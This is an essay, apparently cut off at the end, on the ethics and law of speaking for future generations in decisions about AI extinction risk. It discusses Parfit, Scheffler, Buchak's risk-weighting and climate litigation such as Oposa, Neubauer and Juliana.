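Parfit's 1984 argument about extinction does not depend on anyone having a claim against it. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the war with survivors, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. He reasoned that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% would prevent almost all of human history.

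Parfit pointed out that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness, while people who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would mourn the future achievements that would be lost. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, lists Parfit, Bostrom and Toby Ord among those who think preventing extinction is important because of the number of flourishing lives to come. William MacAskill has defended a similar view.

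The case of the 14-year-old girl is good evidence against some critics' claim that an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for someone. If it would have been better for her to wait, even though having a child at 14 was worse for nobody, then that claim is false. The case doesn't show that an empty world is worse than an inhabited one, because the girl has one child either way, but it removes the simplest reason for denying it.

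A harder objection is that if every extra life worth living makes the world better, and by an amount that doesn't shrink as the population grows, then for any large population of people with excellent lives, some vastly larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In 1984 he looked for a theory that avoided it and also solved the non-identity problem, but admitted he had not found one.

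This matters a good deal to anyone calculating exactly how bad extinction would be. It matters much less to someone who claims only that a long future of good lives is far better than none, because that claim doesn't require believing that more people are always better. But the calculation that a tiny cut in risk justifies a year's delay when future people count does depend on that belief, because it adds up future years without limit.

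Whether the future is valuable for its happiness or its achievements also matters for decisions about AI. AI systems that outlived humanity might continue science and art, perhaps better than people would. A proxy who appealed only to achievements would have to explain why it matters that the achievements are human.

### What the living would lose

Other philosophers object to extinction because of its effects on people alive now. Finneron-Burns argues that it can be wrong because it would cause existing people pain, early death or psychological suffering, such as despair at knowing that nobody will come after them. She does not count the people who would never be born, or the loss of civilisation, because no individual could reject a rule on those grounds. Her account still gives a solid objection to an AI catastrophe, which would kill about eight billion people who never agreed to the risk.

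But her account does not support Parfit's judgement about the two wars. With today's population, the war that spares 1% would kill about 7.9 billion people. Killing the survivors as well would add 80 million deaths, which is a horror, but a much smaller one. And if everybody happily decided to have no more children, it seems that on her account nobody would be doing wrong.

Samuel Scheffler thinks the living have more at stake in extinction than their own survival. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. They would lose no years of life, yet few would be indifferent. A scientist working on a cancer treatment that was decades away would probably see little point in continuing. Scheffler concludes that much of what people value depends on their expectation that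 others will come after them. Living people therefore have reasons to want successors even if they have no duty to them.

Scheffler's argument fits a slow extinction better than a sudden one. In his asteroid story people have years to lose heart, but an AI system that killed everyone within a week would leave little time for anyone's work to become pointless. His reasons would still apply beforehand to people who knew about the risk, and to anyone who simply wants humanity to go on, as a mother wants her children to thrive after her death. They might weaken if AI went well and greatly extended lives, because someone who expected to live for 1,400 years could finish a cathedral herself.

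In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself, somewhat as a great work of art is, and that the right response to that kind of value is to preserve the thing that has it. So he can agree with Parfit that a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people, because only the first destroys humanity. He rejects the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives, and he avoids the repugnant conclusion because preserving something does not mean making as much of it as possible.

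His view gives little guidance about how much risk to accept, though. Museums lend out paintings despite the risk of losing them, and few people would let a stranger die to save a painting. The comparison with art does not show how many early deaths from disease people should accept to make humanity's survival slightly more likely.

It is also unclear what has to survive. Finneron-Burns takes up this question, which Frick left open, in *‘Humanity’* (2024). She doubts that most people, when pressed, think humanity is just all the humans now living. They seem to treat it more like a corporate body independent of its members. AI could make the question practical. If a few thousand people lived on in comfort while machines made every important decision, observers would disagree about whether humanity had survived.

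### What a proxy could say to a developer

Suppose a company could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points by waiting six months to launch a superintelligence. By the arithmetic above, that reduction is too small to justify the wait if only people alive today count, but about twenty times what is needed if 10,000 years of later people count too. What could a proxy for future generations say in favour of waiting?

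If she could rely only on conditional claims, she could not mention the 0.1 points. She would be speaking for the unborn, but about other dangers, such as lock-in. In practice she might achieve a good deal this way, because the same safety work often guards against both. For example, a test of whether people can still switch a system off is relevant to extinction and to a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. She could demand the test for the sake of the people who would have to live under such a system, and it would also help prevent extinction.

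If possible people had a claim to be created, someone speaking for future generations could say that the company owed the delay to the unborn themselves. Only this argument would make her their representative on extinction. But the company could reply that serious philosophers deny that such a claim exists. She would also struggle to say how much the claim weighed against that of a patient who needs a cure this year.

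The impersonal argument supports the delay most strongly because the loss it describes is so large. But if she relied on it, she would be like an official who opposes draining a marsh because a rare orchid grows there. The official may well be right, but he is not representing the orchid. The all-affected principle would not help her either, since it gives a say to people whose interests are at stake, and she would be defending a value. Voters usually settle disagreements about what is valuable, so she would need a good reason to overrule them.

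If she used Scheffler's argument, she would be speaking for the living. She could tell the company that it had counted the years its customers might live but left out their wish for successors. Pollsters could check whether she was right, which they could not do if she spoke for the unborn. If most people preferred the earlier launch, she would have lost the argument. Frick's argument would not depend on such a poll, because humanity could be valuable even if most people failed to see it, but she would then be defending a value again rather than speaking for the living.

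One office could represent future people in decisions about lock-in and argue for humanity's survival in decisions about extinction. Its mandate would need to name survival separately, because if it mentioned only the interests of future generations, a developer could answer that extinction harms none of them, and Finneron-Burns has already made most of that argument.

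## Who could speak for people who cannot choose a spokesperson

Even a mandate that names humanity's survival does not settle who should hold the office, or by what right. Future generations cannot elect a proxy the way constituents elect a member of parliament, and democratic theorists disagree about whether anything could take the place of an election.

### Whether the all-affected principle covers the unborn

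In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces the principle's appeal to people's desire for a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. The principle also answers the question of who should vote in the first place, which an election cannot settle. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected that question.

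Some versions of the all-affected principle give more influence to people with more at stake. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) discusses weighting votes in this way. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) cites several estimates of the future population, and one of the more conservative is about 10,000 future people for every person alive today. If missing out on a whole life counted as a stake, future people would outvote the living on any decision about extinction.

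The all affected principle requires everyone affected by a decision to take part in it. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, the Swedish philosopher Tännsjö points out that this may be impossible to satisfy, because the unborn cannot take part. He also rejects the compromise of including only the people who are available, because their vote would be biased in their own favour. He suggests that if we cannot include everyone, it might be better to include nobody.

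He avoids this difficulty by denying that major political decisions affect people several generations away. He thinks that, because of the non-identity problem, such decisions hardly ever make a distant person's life worse than it would otherwise have been. He also finds it hard to believe that we affect people by not creating them.

Members of Tännsjö's audiences argued that people living near a leaking nuclear waste store surely have an interest in our having stored the waste properly. Tännsjö answers that each of those people, if her life is worth living, should be glad that we stored it as badly as we did, because otherwise she would not exist. He accepts that careless storage may be wrong, but he thinks it would be wrong without being against anybody's interests, so a democracy that works by adding up interests cannot take that wrong into account.

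This is consistent, but it stretches the meaning of "affect". A woman with radiation sickness in 2090 would be baffled to hear that the leak had not affected her. The leak made her ill, even if the policy that led to it is also the reason she was born.

Tännsjö also accepts that in the short run many people will exist whatever we decide. If a company decides this month to train a system that kills everyone five years later, most of the babies conceived over the next few weeks will be the same babies whether or not the company goes ahead, because hardly anyone will change their family plans in response to the decision. Those children do not exist when the company decides, and the system would kill them when they were about four. Their interest in the decision is as clear as that of any toddler alive now. But a proxy who spoke only for them would add little to what the parents of living toddlers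 already say.

Another way to include later generations is to count everyone a decision could affect, a reading that the philosopher Robert Goodin defended in 2007. If only the people actually affected should have a say, a developer who ended humanity would have needed to consult only the living, while one who caused a smaller disaster would have needed to consult the survivors' descendants as well. Counting everyone who could be affected avoids this absurdity, and it also gives a claim to be heard to every person who could ever be born.

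The main rival to the all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whom a law binds. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius 2024) treats the two as the classic principles for deciding who should vote. Ludvig Beckman argues that the living cannot rule over future people in this sense, because future people can repeal any law they dislike. His argument works well for taxes but is much less convincing for an AI system that later people could never switch off. Extinction would also be irreversible, but it would leave nobody for the decision to bind.

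Some theorists start from the nature of democracy rather than from who is affected by a decision. *Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* describes democracy as taking turns at governing and being governed. Anyone who accepts her own turn has agreed in principle that others will govern after her, including people not yet born. This argument avoids Tännsjö's puzzles because it concerns what living citizens have committed themselves to. It explains why citizens should object when a developer risks extinction, which would deprive everyone else of their turn, but not why anyone in particular should speak for the unborn.

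### Substitutes for an election

Unlike voters, future people cannot choose a representative, tell her what they want or remove her if she lets them down. The first two limits are less serious, since politicians often represent people who voted against them and seldom receive clear instructions. The third matters more, because the threat of removal gives a representative a reason to care what her constituents think.

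In 1983 Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren suggested reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of future generations. They pointed out that lawyers and trustees already act for the dead, and for unborn descendants when someone has set up a trust for them. Tännsjö was not persuaded, because future generations could never hold such representatives responsible. Another weakness of the comparison is that the living would write the mandate of anyone representing future generations, and they have their own interests in decisions about extinction. Someone who sets up a trust, by contrast, is giving away their own money and can say what it is for.

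Kristian Skagen Ekeli, a Norwegian philosopher, has developed the idea of reserved seats further. It is hard to decide who should choose the members. Those elected by ordinary voters would answer to living people, like the rest of the legislature, while those chosen by environmental groups would answer to those groups. Ekeli has also proposed letting a minority of legislators delay bills that might seriously harm posterity. That would avoid having to choose special representatives, but it would depend on enough ordinary legislators caring about future generations.

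The political theorist Dennis Thompson gives those who speak for future people a narrower job. In his account of democratic trusteeship, the living are trustees of the democratic process, with a duty to leave later citizens able to govern themselves. A trustee could object to an AI system that let a ruling party stay in power forever, without having any view on how people in 2090 ought to vote. She could also object to extinction because it would end self-government, though it would be odd to call that the main thing wrong with killing everyone.

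Karsten Klint Jensen, a Danish philosopher, argues that future people are owed consideration but not representation. A town council that builds a sewer large enough for a growing population is considering future residents, and it doesn't need to give them seats. In the case of extinction, consideration is easier to justify philosophically than representation, because a government can consider the value of humanity's future without claiming to represent anyone in it. In practice, though, the people who must consider future generations are the ones who gain from a quick launch, and they can easily claim to have done so without doing it. On Jensen's view, a proxy could still be useful for making sure that future people are considered.

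### Byskov and Hyams's criteria

Byskov and Hyams give the fullest recent account of who should speak for future people in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (2022). They start from the political theorist Michael Saward's idea that a representative claims to stand for people, who can accept or reject the claim. Future people can do neither, so Byskov and Hyams ask whether we can reasonably expect that they would approve of the representative if they could. They compare the representative to a relative who must decide on an unconscious patient's treatment by asking what the patient would have chosen.

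Any candidate could claim that future people would approve of her, so Byskov and Hyams add two requirements that living people can check. She must have lived with the harms of climate change or similar hazards, because they think a briefing cannot teach what it is like to lose a home to a flood. She must also be motivated to represent future people fairly. Since ambitious candidates can fake concern, Byskov and Hyams prefer to rely on psychological research, which finds that people who have been through similar experiences tend to feel empathy, and that empathy makes them want to help. Both requirements favor people whom climate change is already harming.

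One objection to letting flood victims speak for future generations is that they might want sea walls paid for with debt that their grandchildren would have to repay. Byskov and Hyams reply that flood victims and future generations mostly need the same things, such as less inequality, and that empathy would guide the victims' choices. They also accept that such a representative would be one-sided, as a defence lawyer is in a trial with a fair judge. They think the institution should balance her power against that of people who represent the present.

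Choosing spokespeople by their experience of a harm works for climate change because it already has victims. It also works for some dangers from AI. Someone who has lived under a police state knows things about permanent dictatorship that an engineer does not, and a nurse who worked through an epidemic knows something about engineered diseases. But nobody has experienced extinction, and nobody will be able to describe it afterwards. The experience that matters most is having a life and expecting other people to come later, and nearly everyone has that, so it doesn't single out anyone as a spokesperson.

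The objection about sea walls is also much stronger for AI. A flood victim and her great-granddaughter both want lower emissions, or at least neither loses much from them. But if the optimists are right, the people who suffer most today from a lack of advanced AI are patients with diseases it might cure. They could want an early launch at a risk their descendants would refuse, so choosing proxies based on how much they suffer today could produce ones with the wrong incentive.

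The test of motivation is more useful because it would rule out anyone with shares in an AI developer, and probably anyone who hoped to work for one. It would also call for some care in choosing a proxy who had spent a career predicting disaster, since she would have a reputation to protect.

Future people's approval cannot show that a proxy did well, because most of the people who could judge her would not exist if she had acted differently. Byskov and Hyams do not consider this difficulty, and set the non-identity problem aside as making no difference to their argument. Suppose a proxy wins a ten-year delay to a superintelligence. The people alive in 2150 will owe their existence to the delay and can be grateful to her. If she had lost, different people would be alive in 2150, and they could be glad that she lost. One could ask instead what a person would want if she did not know which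 of these futures she would be born into, or whether she would be born at all. But that person is imaginary, so the living would have to decide what she wants.

### What future people would want

A proxy for people in 2150 would not know their religion, their politics or whether they cared about forests, and might not even know what sort of bodies they had. Living people disagree about whether a 1,400-year life would be good, and people who had grown up expecting one might see a 73-year life as a tragedy, or might envy it. *Public deliberation and the inclusion of future generations* identifies this pluralism of values, along with the non-identity problem, as an obstacle to representing people who do not exist yet.

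Survival is the easiest interest to attribute to future people. Whatever people in 2150 want to do, they will have to be alive to do it, so a proxy can say without knowing their tastes that they would object to an AI system killing them. The exceptions are people whose lives are so bad that they would rather die. A proxy could reasonably assume that they will be a minority unless she had evidence of something like a cruel permanent dictatorship.

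But this covers only people who will exist when the danger comes. Extinction this decade would prevent the people of 2150 from being born, and no amount of knowledge about the future would settle whether they can have an interest in being born.

People's desire to survive also doesn't determine what risks they would take for other things. Most people want to live but still accept the risk of a car crash to go to the beach. Two people who agreed about all the probabilities and benefits of superintelligence could disagree about whether to take the chance.

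### Whether a proxy must be cautious

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that reasonable people can differ in how much weight they put on bad outcomes. One person might reasonably give up a safe career in law for a small chance of success as a musician, while another keeps it. Buchak's rule for choosing on someone else's behalf is to use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise to assume that the person is as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

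In Buchak's example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to arrive late because he was fixing the belts, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to take the risk and be on time. We know very little about future people's attitudes to risk, so Buchak concludes that decisions that mostly affect them should be very cautious. We can't simply use our own attitudes, since future people never authorised us to and may not resemble us.

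Her method is to start with the value of the worst outcome and add the gain from avoiding it, multiplied by a number smaller than the probability of avoiding it. For a choice with only two outcomes,

value = worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst),

where *p* is the probability of the best outcome. A person who simply averages has *r*(*p*) = *p*. A very cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, which puts 82% of the weight on the worse half of the possibilities. In Buchak's simplified climate example, unrestricted emissions bring a 5% chance of severe warming and strict limits reduce it to 1%. The numbers for value are invented, and the last column follows from her formula.

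| Policy | Value to future people with severe warming | Value without it | Ordinary average | Very cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted emissions (5% risk) | −10,000 | 500 | −25 | −764 |
| Strict limits (1% risk) | −10,000 | 0 | −100 | −248 |

Someone who averages over the possible outcomes would choose unrestricted emissions, but a very cautious person would choose the limits. Under Buchak's rule, we should treat future people as very cautious. A large enough benefit can still outweigh a small risk under this rule, so it doesn't consider only the worst case.

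The same formula lowers the acceptable-risk limits for superintelligence. With *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, Bostrom's 97% limit, which counts only living people, falls to about 76%. If there are 1,000 future people for each living person, and those future people gain nothing from superintelligence, the limit falls from 1.8% to about 0.7%. Caution therefore lowers the limit less than counting future people does.

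A very cautious rule for decisions under risk may not even favour survival. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, argued in 2022 that humanity's continued existence is a gamble, because the future could be wonderful or could contain enormous suffering. Suppose, for illustration, that the future has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −500, and that extinction counts as zero. The average is 40, so survival is better. Under a very cautious rule, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, the value is about −39, so extinction is better. Pettigrew took this conclusion as a reason to doubt, rather than follow, arguments that derive humanity's priorities from a theory of value and a rule for decisions under risk.

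A proxy who followed Buchak's rule could end up favouring extinction when an AI system threatened something worse. For example, extreme caution could favour a larger chance of extinction over a small chance of a miserable permanent dictatorship, depending on how bad the dictatorship was.

Mogensen (2024) argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that respect for future people supports neither Buchak's conclusion nor Pettigrew's. He imagines a lottery with 100 tickets that affects two cautious people, Afryea and Beom-seok. One option gives Afryea $1 million for certain and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million. The other gives Afryea an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and gives Beom-seok an 11% chance of $1 million. Both prefer the first option. Yet for every ticket, the two options pay out the same amounts, though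 sometimes to the other person. Someone who considered only the total would see no difference between the options, and so could choose the one that neither person wants.

Respecting people's attitudes to risk therefore means working out how good the gamble is for each person before adding up the results. But that is impossible for somebody who exists in only some of the outcomes. If a launch might prevent a woman's birth, there is no figure for how well off she would be if she were never born. Scoring it as zero would assume that people who never exist have a level of welfare, which Mogensen finds as incredible as the idea that logic has a temperature. Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future. He also considers working out each person's prospects assuming she exists, and shows that this can rank an option lower merely because it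 adds someone with a life worth living.

Pettigrew replies that what we must justify to other people is our attitude to risk, and that we may then apply that attitude to total welfare. Mogensen answers that telling Afryea and Beom-seok we had used their own attitude to risk would hardly excuse us for picking the option they both disliked. That seems right, and it counts against Buchak's climate policy as well as Pettigrew's reply, since climate policy also changes who will be born.

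If Mogensen is right, a proxy cannot justify opposing a launch by saying that the unborn would have wanted her to be careful. She still has good reason to wait and learn more, because extinction is irreversible and the estimates of its probability are poor. But whoever wrote her mandate would have to decide how careful she should be and which outcome she should treat as the worst.

### Power without anyone to answer to

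All this gives the proxy a great deal of discretion, which she might use to enforce her own opinions. The people sometimes correct politicians who claim to know what they want, but nobody will correct a proxy who claims to know what the unborn want. Working out how to benefit the distant future is also very hard, so governments would be tempted to leave it to those who claim expertise. On AI, many of the people with the best claim to expertise work for the developers. Barrett and Schmidt also note that billionaires provide much of the private money for long-term causes, which some critics consider undemocratic.

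Extinction makes this worse because preventing it can seem to justify anything. Ross Mittiga has argued that a state can legitimately use otherwise illegitimate emergency powers when the stakes are high enough, as they may be with climate change. This argument would have no obvious limit if applied to a technology that might kill everyone. Barrett and Schmidt answer that most theorists deny that a government can make itself legitimate by doing enough good. They add that a permanent state of emergency could itself lead to permanent tyranny, which a proxy for future people should want to prevent.

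In *Intergenerational Legitimacy*, Emmelhainz defends using experts to represent future people. He thinks this makes democracy more complete, because a conflict between science and the opinions of people now alive is not a conflict between science and democracy. His argument works better for climate change than for AI. A climate scientist can estimate what emissions will do to harvests in 2090 and explain how she got the figure. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance that a new AI system will kill everyone, so a panel of experts on that question would offer judgement more than science.

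If experts know little more than anyone else about the danger from AI, there is less reason to put them in charge. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. A large and varied body of citizens might then judge the danger better than a commissioner would. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong, a bigger group does worse, and nobody knows whether people are more likely to be right or wrong when they judge risks from AI.

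Democracies do not seem to treat future generations worse than other governments do. Roman Krznaric's comparison, the only systematic one Barrett and Schmidt know of, found that more democratic countries scored higher on care for later generations. Authoritarian governments also have a poor record on the environment. These are only correlations, and wealth may explain them, since richer countries tend to be both more democratic and better able to plan. Still, they give little support for suspending democracy to protect future generations.

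Critics should also compare the proxy with the present arrangement, in which the unelected heads of a few companies make decisions that could affect everyone who will ever live. Even a proxy who answered to nobody would be no less accountable to future people than those executives are.

Living people could at least authorise a proxy for future generations on their own behalf, as parents name a guardian in a will. Barrett and Schmidt cite a survey in which most lawyers and members of the public thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. If a legislature created the office, living voters could also abolish it. That power would check a proxy who abused her position, but it would also let voters get rid of one who had merely become inconvenient. Many countries deal with the same problem for judges by giving them long fixed terms and allowing removal only for misconduct.

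How much any of this matters depends on the proxy's powers. Suppose she could delay a launch by two months, and the optimists are right that superintelligence would quickly end most deaths. At the present rate, about ten million people would die during the delay, and their families would be entitled to ask who had wanted it. If she could only advise, the company or government would still make the decision and take the blame for it, but could also ignore her.

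## Whether courts let anyone sue for future generations

A proxy whose advice a company ignored might go to court, because a judge can order the company to stop. But judges first ask whether a person may bring the case at all. In American federal courts, a claimant must show that she has suffered or will imminently suffer an injury of her own, that the defendant caused it, and that an order within the court's power would probably put it right. A farmer whose well was poisoned by a factory can easily meet this test, but a neighbour with clean water who is merely angry about the factory can't.

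Courts in some other countries let any citizen sue over certain public wrongs, but most still try to keep out the *actio popularis*, a case that anyone could bring on behalf of everybody.

Although people not yet born have not been injured, judges in England routinely act for them in one kind of case. Under a 1958 law, judges can approve changes to a family trust on behalf of descendants who do not exist yet. This is uncontroversial because there is a fund, a document that gives the descendants a share of it, and a fairly simple question about whether the change benefits them. If no descendants are born, nobody has lost anything. Lawyers have spent about thirty years trying to do something similar for forests and the climate, where there is no fund or document.

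### The children who sued for the unborn

In *Oposa v. Factoran*, Filipino children, acting through their parents, asked a court to cancel the government's logging licences. They claimed to represent their own generation and "generations yet unborn". A lower court threw the case out, but the Supreme Court of the Philippines reinstated it in 1993. The judges had "no difficulty in ruling" that the children could sue for succeeding generations (main passage reproduced in HURIGHTS OSAKA, 1993). They based this on "intergenerational responsibility", reasoning that by asserting their own right to a healthy environment, the children were also doing their duty to preserve it for later generations.

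*Oposa* is still the clearest example of a country's highest court accepting a claim in the name of the unborn, though the children who sued could probably have done so for themselves alone, because the Philippine constitution already gave them a right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court decided only that they deserved a trial, and did not rule on whether the licences were lawful. In 2010 the court adopted procedural rules that let any Filipino citizen sue on behalf of generations yet unborn, but those rules cover environmental laws and would not help someone suing an AI developer.

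Marvic Leonen, a judge on the same court, later criticised the ruling. In 2015 the court decided a case about oil exploration that two lawyers had brought in the name of whales and dolphins, and Leonen warned in a separate opinion against suing for the unborn as well. He wrote that nobody can know future people's true interests, and that a judgment might shut out others who had taken no part in the case. The second problem is more worrying for extinction. If a badly prepared claimant sued an AI developer on behalf of everyone who will ever live, and lost, the developer would argue that nobody else could bring the same claim.

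Only a handful of courts have gone as far as the court in *Oposa*, according to the Environmental Law Institute. The institute lists a 2016 case in Pakistan, brought by a young girl, and, on some interpretations, a 1997 case in Chile and a 2015 case in the Netherlands. In the Dutch case, the Urgenda foundation sued to make the state cut emissions faster, and the first court accepted that Urgenda could also speak for future generations. The appeal court found in 2018 that it did not need to consider future generations, because Dutch people already alive would suffer from climate change.

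### Living claimants and later burdens

Judges elsewhere have usually taken the same approach as the Dutch appeal court. Lawsuits that invoke the interests of future generations have increased sharply, according to *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance*, and so have rulings that protect those interests to some extent. Living people bring nearly all of these cases and rely on their own rights.

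The claimants in the German case *Neubauer* were minors and adults, some of them living in Bangladesh and Nepal, according to the law professor Gerd Winter. They challenged a 2019 law that set Germany's emissions limits up to 2030. The country's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, found that the law violated fundamental rights because it gave too little detail about emissions cuts from 2031 onwards, according to the court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). It rejected the rest of the complaints.

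The judges reasoned that Germany could emit only a limited amount in total. If it used up most of that before 2030, it would later have to make drastic cuts that would restrict almost everything people do. Someone who was twenty in 2021 would live through those cuts, so the law already threatened her own freedom. The court called this an "advance interference-like effect", according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog.

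In *Neubauer*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that people not yet born have no fundamental rights in the present, so they were not claimants. According to the headnotes of its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the state's duty to protect life can still create "an objective duty to protect future generations", which binds the state even though nobody holds a matching right. Living people won the case, and later generations benefited because parliament responded by tightening the law within months. Some commentators have mistakenly described the case as a victory for the rights of future generations.

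The reasoning in *Neubauer* would suit a case about permanent dictatorship quite well. A student could argue that a government surveillance system that nobody could later switch off would take away her own freedom in 2050. She could also object to extinction, but only on the ground that it would cut short her own life.

### The Strasbourg ruling

KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, and four of its members complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They argued that heatwaves were especially dangerous for women of their age. In 2024 the association won, but the Court ruled that the four women could not sue as individuals. The headnote to *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) describes the threshold for individuals as "especially high". Each woman had to show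 that climate change exposed her personally to intense harm and that she had a pressing need for protection.

The association only had to show that it was lawfully set up, existed to defend people against such threats, and was genuinely able to represent them. It did not have to prove that any of its members would have passed the test for individuals. ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* describes this test for associations as new.

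The ruling is only a partial model for a body that speaks for future generations. The judges recognised that associations may be one of the few ways for badly represented people to be heard. But the environmental law group ELAW quotes their statement that states' legal obligations extend to "individuals currently alive", alongside an acknowledgement that future generations will probably carry a heavier burden. The judges also justified the relaxed rule by the special features of climate change, so an association worried about AI would have to persuade them to extend it.

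### A decade in the American courts

*Juliana v. United States* came closest to putting future generations before an American court. Twenty-one young people sued the federal government in 2015, and the suit also named "future generations" as a plaintiff, with the climate scientist James Hansen as their guardian. The plaintiffs asked the courts to order the government to draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuels.

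In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that some of the young people had shown a real injury and had enough evidence of its cause to go to trial. It still dismissed the case by two votes to one, ruling that no court could supervise a national energy plan. The judges did not have to decide whether unborn people could be plaintiffs, because that ruling would have barred any plaintiff.

The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences while an asteroid approaches. She argued that the Constitution assumes the nation will last, so judges may intervene when the government wilfully destroys it. Her dissent is the most useful American opinion for anyone who wants to sue over extinction, but the majority ruled the other way.

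The claimants tried again by asking for less. A district judge let them amend their complaint to fix what she called "a narrow deficiency", partly because the Supreme Court had since accepted that a partial remedy could be enough, according to University College Cork's *Juliana v. US*. The appeals court ordered the case dismissed again in May 2024. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025, when the lead plaintiff was 29, according to the ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement' ends*. The case never reached trial, but the government's lawyers complained in a Justice Department (2025) statement that it had tied up the country in litigation for nearly a decade.

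### Two opinions in 2025

International courts can also give advisory opinions, which answer a legal question without deciding a dispute. Only certain bodies may request one, but they don't need to show that they have been injured.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice answered the UN General Assembly's questions about what states must do about climate change and what consequences they face for harming "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations". The court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing law, so governments must take the interests of future people into account when they carry out their duties. The opinion did not allow future people to bring claims. But it found that some climate duties are owed to the whole international community, so a state can complain of a breach without having suffered special harm itself. That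 may be the more useful idea for extinction risk, since one government could object on behalf of everybody. The government would need a rule of international law about dangerous AI to rely on, and a court with authority over the other state. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice acknowledged that they could destroy civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem. But it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in self-defence when its own survival was at stake.

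The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in a 2025 opinion requested by Chile and Colombia. It recognised a right to a healthy climate that protects the collective interests of present and future generations, and urged governments to open their courts to collective claims. A bare majority also held that no state may ever permit conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecological balance on which life depends. This is probably the closest an international human rights court has come to a ban on causing extinction. But an engineered disease that killed only humans would leave that balance mostly intact, so the rule might not cover extinction caused by an AI system in this way.

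### Survival in declarations and constitutions

In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a declaration on the responsibilities of present generations towards future generations. Under Article 3, present generations should strive to ensure "the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". The declaration is not binding, and "should strive" is weak wording. But it makes humanity's survival a responsibility of the living without giving anyone a right to be born, so even a lawyer who denied that unborn people have any claims could accept it. A proxy for future generations could borrow the wording for her mandate.

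A group of human rights experts asserted in the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) that future generations already have human rights under international law. Recent UN texts, by contrast, mention only future generations' interests, according to OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles*. The 58 people who endorsed the principles include current and former UN officials, but they signed in a personal capacity, and the principles do not bind states.

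Several of the principles could support a lawsuit against an AI developer. Under Principle 17, a state violates future generations' rights if it develops or uses AI systems that threaten their full enjoyment of those rights. Principle 25 requires businesses to look for such dangers in their own products. Principle 30 gives the representatives of future victims standing in court. Principle 9 places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with a dangerous activity, and the burden grows with the scale of the threat. Under that rule, an AI company would have to prove its next system safe instead of waiting for a critic to prove it dangerous.

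The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations define future generations as those who "do not yet exist but will exist". If an AI system ended humanity, no later generations would exist to meet this definition. Principle 29 likewise defines victims as future generations who face a substantial risk of suffering violations, which leaves out people whom extinction prevented from being born.

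Principle 4 of the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) recognises no right of embryos or fetuses to be born and no duty on any individual to give birth. The clause protects women's decisions about pregnancy and does not concern extinction. But anyone who argues that people not yet conceived have a right to be created is asking for more than the drafters gave a fetus. *Fetal and Abortion Rights Under the Maastricht Principles* (2025) argues that the clause undermines the principles' purpose and conflicts with the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

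A proxy could still cite Principle 9, which calls for strong precaution against conduct that threatens the Earth's ability to sustain human life. Its wording fits a nuclear winter better than a rogue AI system that killed everyone but left the Earth habitable. The principle isn't binding, but if it were, I suspect most judges would not insist on that distinction.

Some lawyers think it is a mistake to treat future people as having rights now. Luísa Cristina Pinto e Netto, in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, argues that the consequences of doing so for standing, remedies and the responsibilities of institutions have had too little attention. That worry is fair about extinction in particular, because if unborn people have the same rights as the living and outnumber them thousands to one, a judge who took those rights seriously would find it hard to allow anything risky.

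National constitutions, unlike the Maastricht Principles, are binding. *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Araujo and Koessler, 2021) found that 81 of 196, or 41%, mention future generations. Fewer than ten did up to the 1960s, according to the Green European Journal's *Politics of the Future*. Most of the clauses concern the environment or natural resources, and some limit public debt. Few have had much effect in court, though Hungary's gave its ombudsman for future generations a basis for arguments. A clause can also matter without giving anyone a new right to sue, because judges may use it to interpret the rights of living people, as the German court did.

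### What legal academics think

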